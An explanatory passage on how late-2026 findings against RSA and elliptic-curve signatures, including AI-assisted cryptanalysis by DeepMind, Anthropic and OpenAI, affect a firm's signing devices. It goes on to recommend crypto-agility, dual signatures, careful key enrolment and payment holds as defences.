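All the devices in the table depend on mathematics that outsiders can study. If someone finds a practical way to compute a secret key from the public one, a tamper-resistant case is useless, because the thief doesn't need the device. He could sign the €8,000 order on his own computer, and the bank couldn't tell his signature from the manager's.

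Two announcements in late 2026 bear on this risk. The earlier one, in November, concerns RSA, a widely used scheme whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers into primes. AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures and factor keys for 1024-bit RSA with fewer resources than before. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

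Forging one signature takes four billion requests even for the short keys, according to Antipov (2026) in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, which also reports that DeepMind cut the computation required by a factor of 3.5. If the attacker has to send those requests to a signing device that answers 100 a second, the attack would take about 15 months. At a firm that signs 200 orders a day, a module that counted its signatures would reveal the attack within minutes. The firm should still replace any 1024-bit keys, because counting doesn't help against an attacker who factors the key elsewhere.

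The later announcement is potentially much more serious. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on. The flaws are mathematical, so a software update can't remove them without changing the scheme. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, are unaffected. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

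They didn't disclose which schemes are affected, how much an attack would cost, or whether it could forge signatures as well as read encrypted messages. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. This gives others time to upgrade, but a firm has to guess which of its devices to replace first.

Several specialists have tried to work out whether the signatures can be broken from an advisory that the NSA published on 2 December. In it, the NSA asks organisations to look for certain algorithms, including most elliptic curves smaller than P-384. Many passkeys and most cryptocurrency wallets use 256-bit curves. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that those curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

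Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced. The NSA already recommended P-384 and long RSA keys in earlier guidance, so it would probably have listed the smaller curves even if no one had found a new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm from each family, so an algorithm it leaves out isn't necessarily insecure.

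Hurst and Garrett's objection weakens the argument from the list, but there is other evidence. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had received a briefing and gave advice on replacing "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". He knows more than readers of the list, but his advice doesn't show what is broken. Bitcoin fell to a two-year low amid the warnings, according to *Prince* (Constantin, 2026). The fall shows that investors were worried, but it isn't evidence about the mathematics.

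| Signature scheme | What the announcements mean for it |
|---|---|
| RSA with 1024-bit keys | A legacy scheme that is now cheaper to attack and should go |
| RSA with keys of 2048 bits or more | Still secure against DeepMind's methods; nobody has said publicly whether the undisclosed weaknesses affect it |
| 256-bit elliptic curves | Probably much weaker according to Valsorda; Hurst thinks the advisory doesn't settle it |
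| P-384 elliptic curve | Possibly acceptable for a while, in Valsorda's view |
| ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard | Unaffected, according to Anthropic and OpenAI |

There is some doubt about ML-DSA too. In the same week, Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind ML-DSA and a related encryption standard. Otto reports that the research described no practical attack but left the company "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. He connects the NSA's advisory to this research, but Anthropic and OpenAI say the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to the research. Valsorda finds it slightly reassuring that the labs have examined the new standards and found only a theoretical result.

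### Signatures that can be replaced

The firm can't tell which scheme will fail next, so it needs to be able to change schemes quickly, which engineers call *crypto-agility*. This requires a list of every device that signs or checks signatures, and a bank that accepts new kinds of key.

During the change, the bank could require two signatures on each order *m*, one from an old scheme and one from a new scheme. It would pay only if

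*Verify*ₒₗ𝒹(*pk*ₒ, H(*m*), *sₒ*) = 1 **and** *Verify*ₙₑ𝓌(*pkₙ*, H(*m*), *sₙ*) = 1.

A forger has to break both signature schemes only if the bank requires both signatures. If the bank accepts either one so that old devices still work, he needs to break only the weaker scheme, which can cancel the benefit of buying new devices. The two schemes should also rest on different mathematics.

Enrolling the new key is the most delicate step. If the bank accepts a new key because the request was signed with the manager's old one, anyone who can forge her old signature can enrol his own key. She should therefore switch before attacks on the old scheme become practical, and confirm the new key at a branch or through a colleague's separate approval. Devices that accept updates signed with an old scheme have the same problem. A forger could send them malicious firmware, so their makers need to protect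 the update process first.

Requiring several signers doesn't solve this problem by itself. If three of five managers must sign and all five use the same 256-bit curve, one mathematical discovery could expose every key. Using devices from different makers reduces the risk that one firmware flaw affects everyone, but the makers may all have chosen the same curve, so the firm has to vary the algorithm as well as the maker.

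Smaller interfaces reduce the chance of failures like those of DigiNotar and the Visa module. A device with 150 commands has 150³, or about 3.4 million, possible sequences of three commands, while a device with five has 125, not counting the data someone could send with each command. Designers can examine 125 sequences thoroughly, and may be able to use a proof checker to prove that none of them produces a signature without the manager's approval. The proof wouldn't cover physical attacks or weaknesses in the signature scheme, but it would rule out the mistakes that Bond and Anderson found.

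A one-day hold on payments to changed accounts also helps if a thief has copied a key, misused a device or forged a signature, provided the bank enforces the hold and sends the manager the details through a channel the agent can't use. If she is notified of an €8,000 payment she never approved, she can cancel it without knowing how the thief got the signature. The cancellation mustn't depend on the same key, or the thief could use it to confirm his own payment. She also has to read the notice that day. DigiNotar didn't discover any of its false certificates for nine days, though its test would have found the first one much sooner if it had been working.
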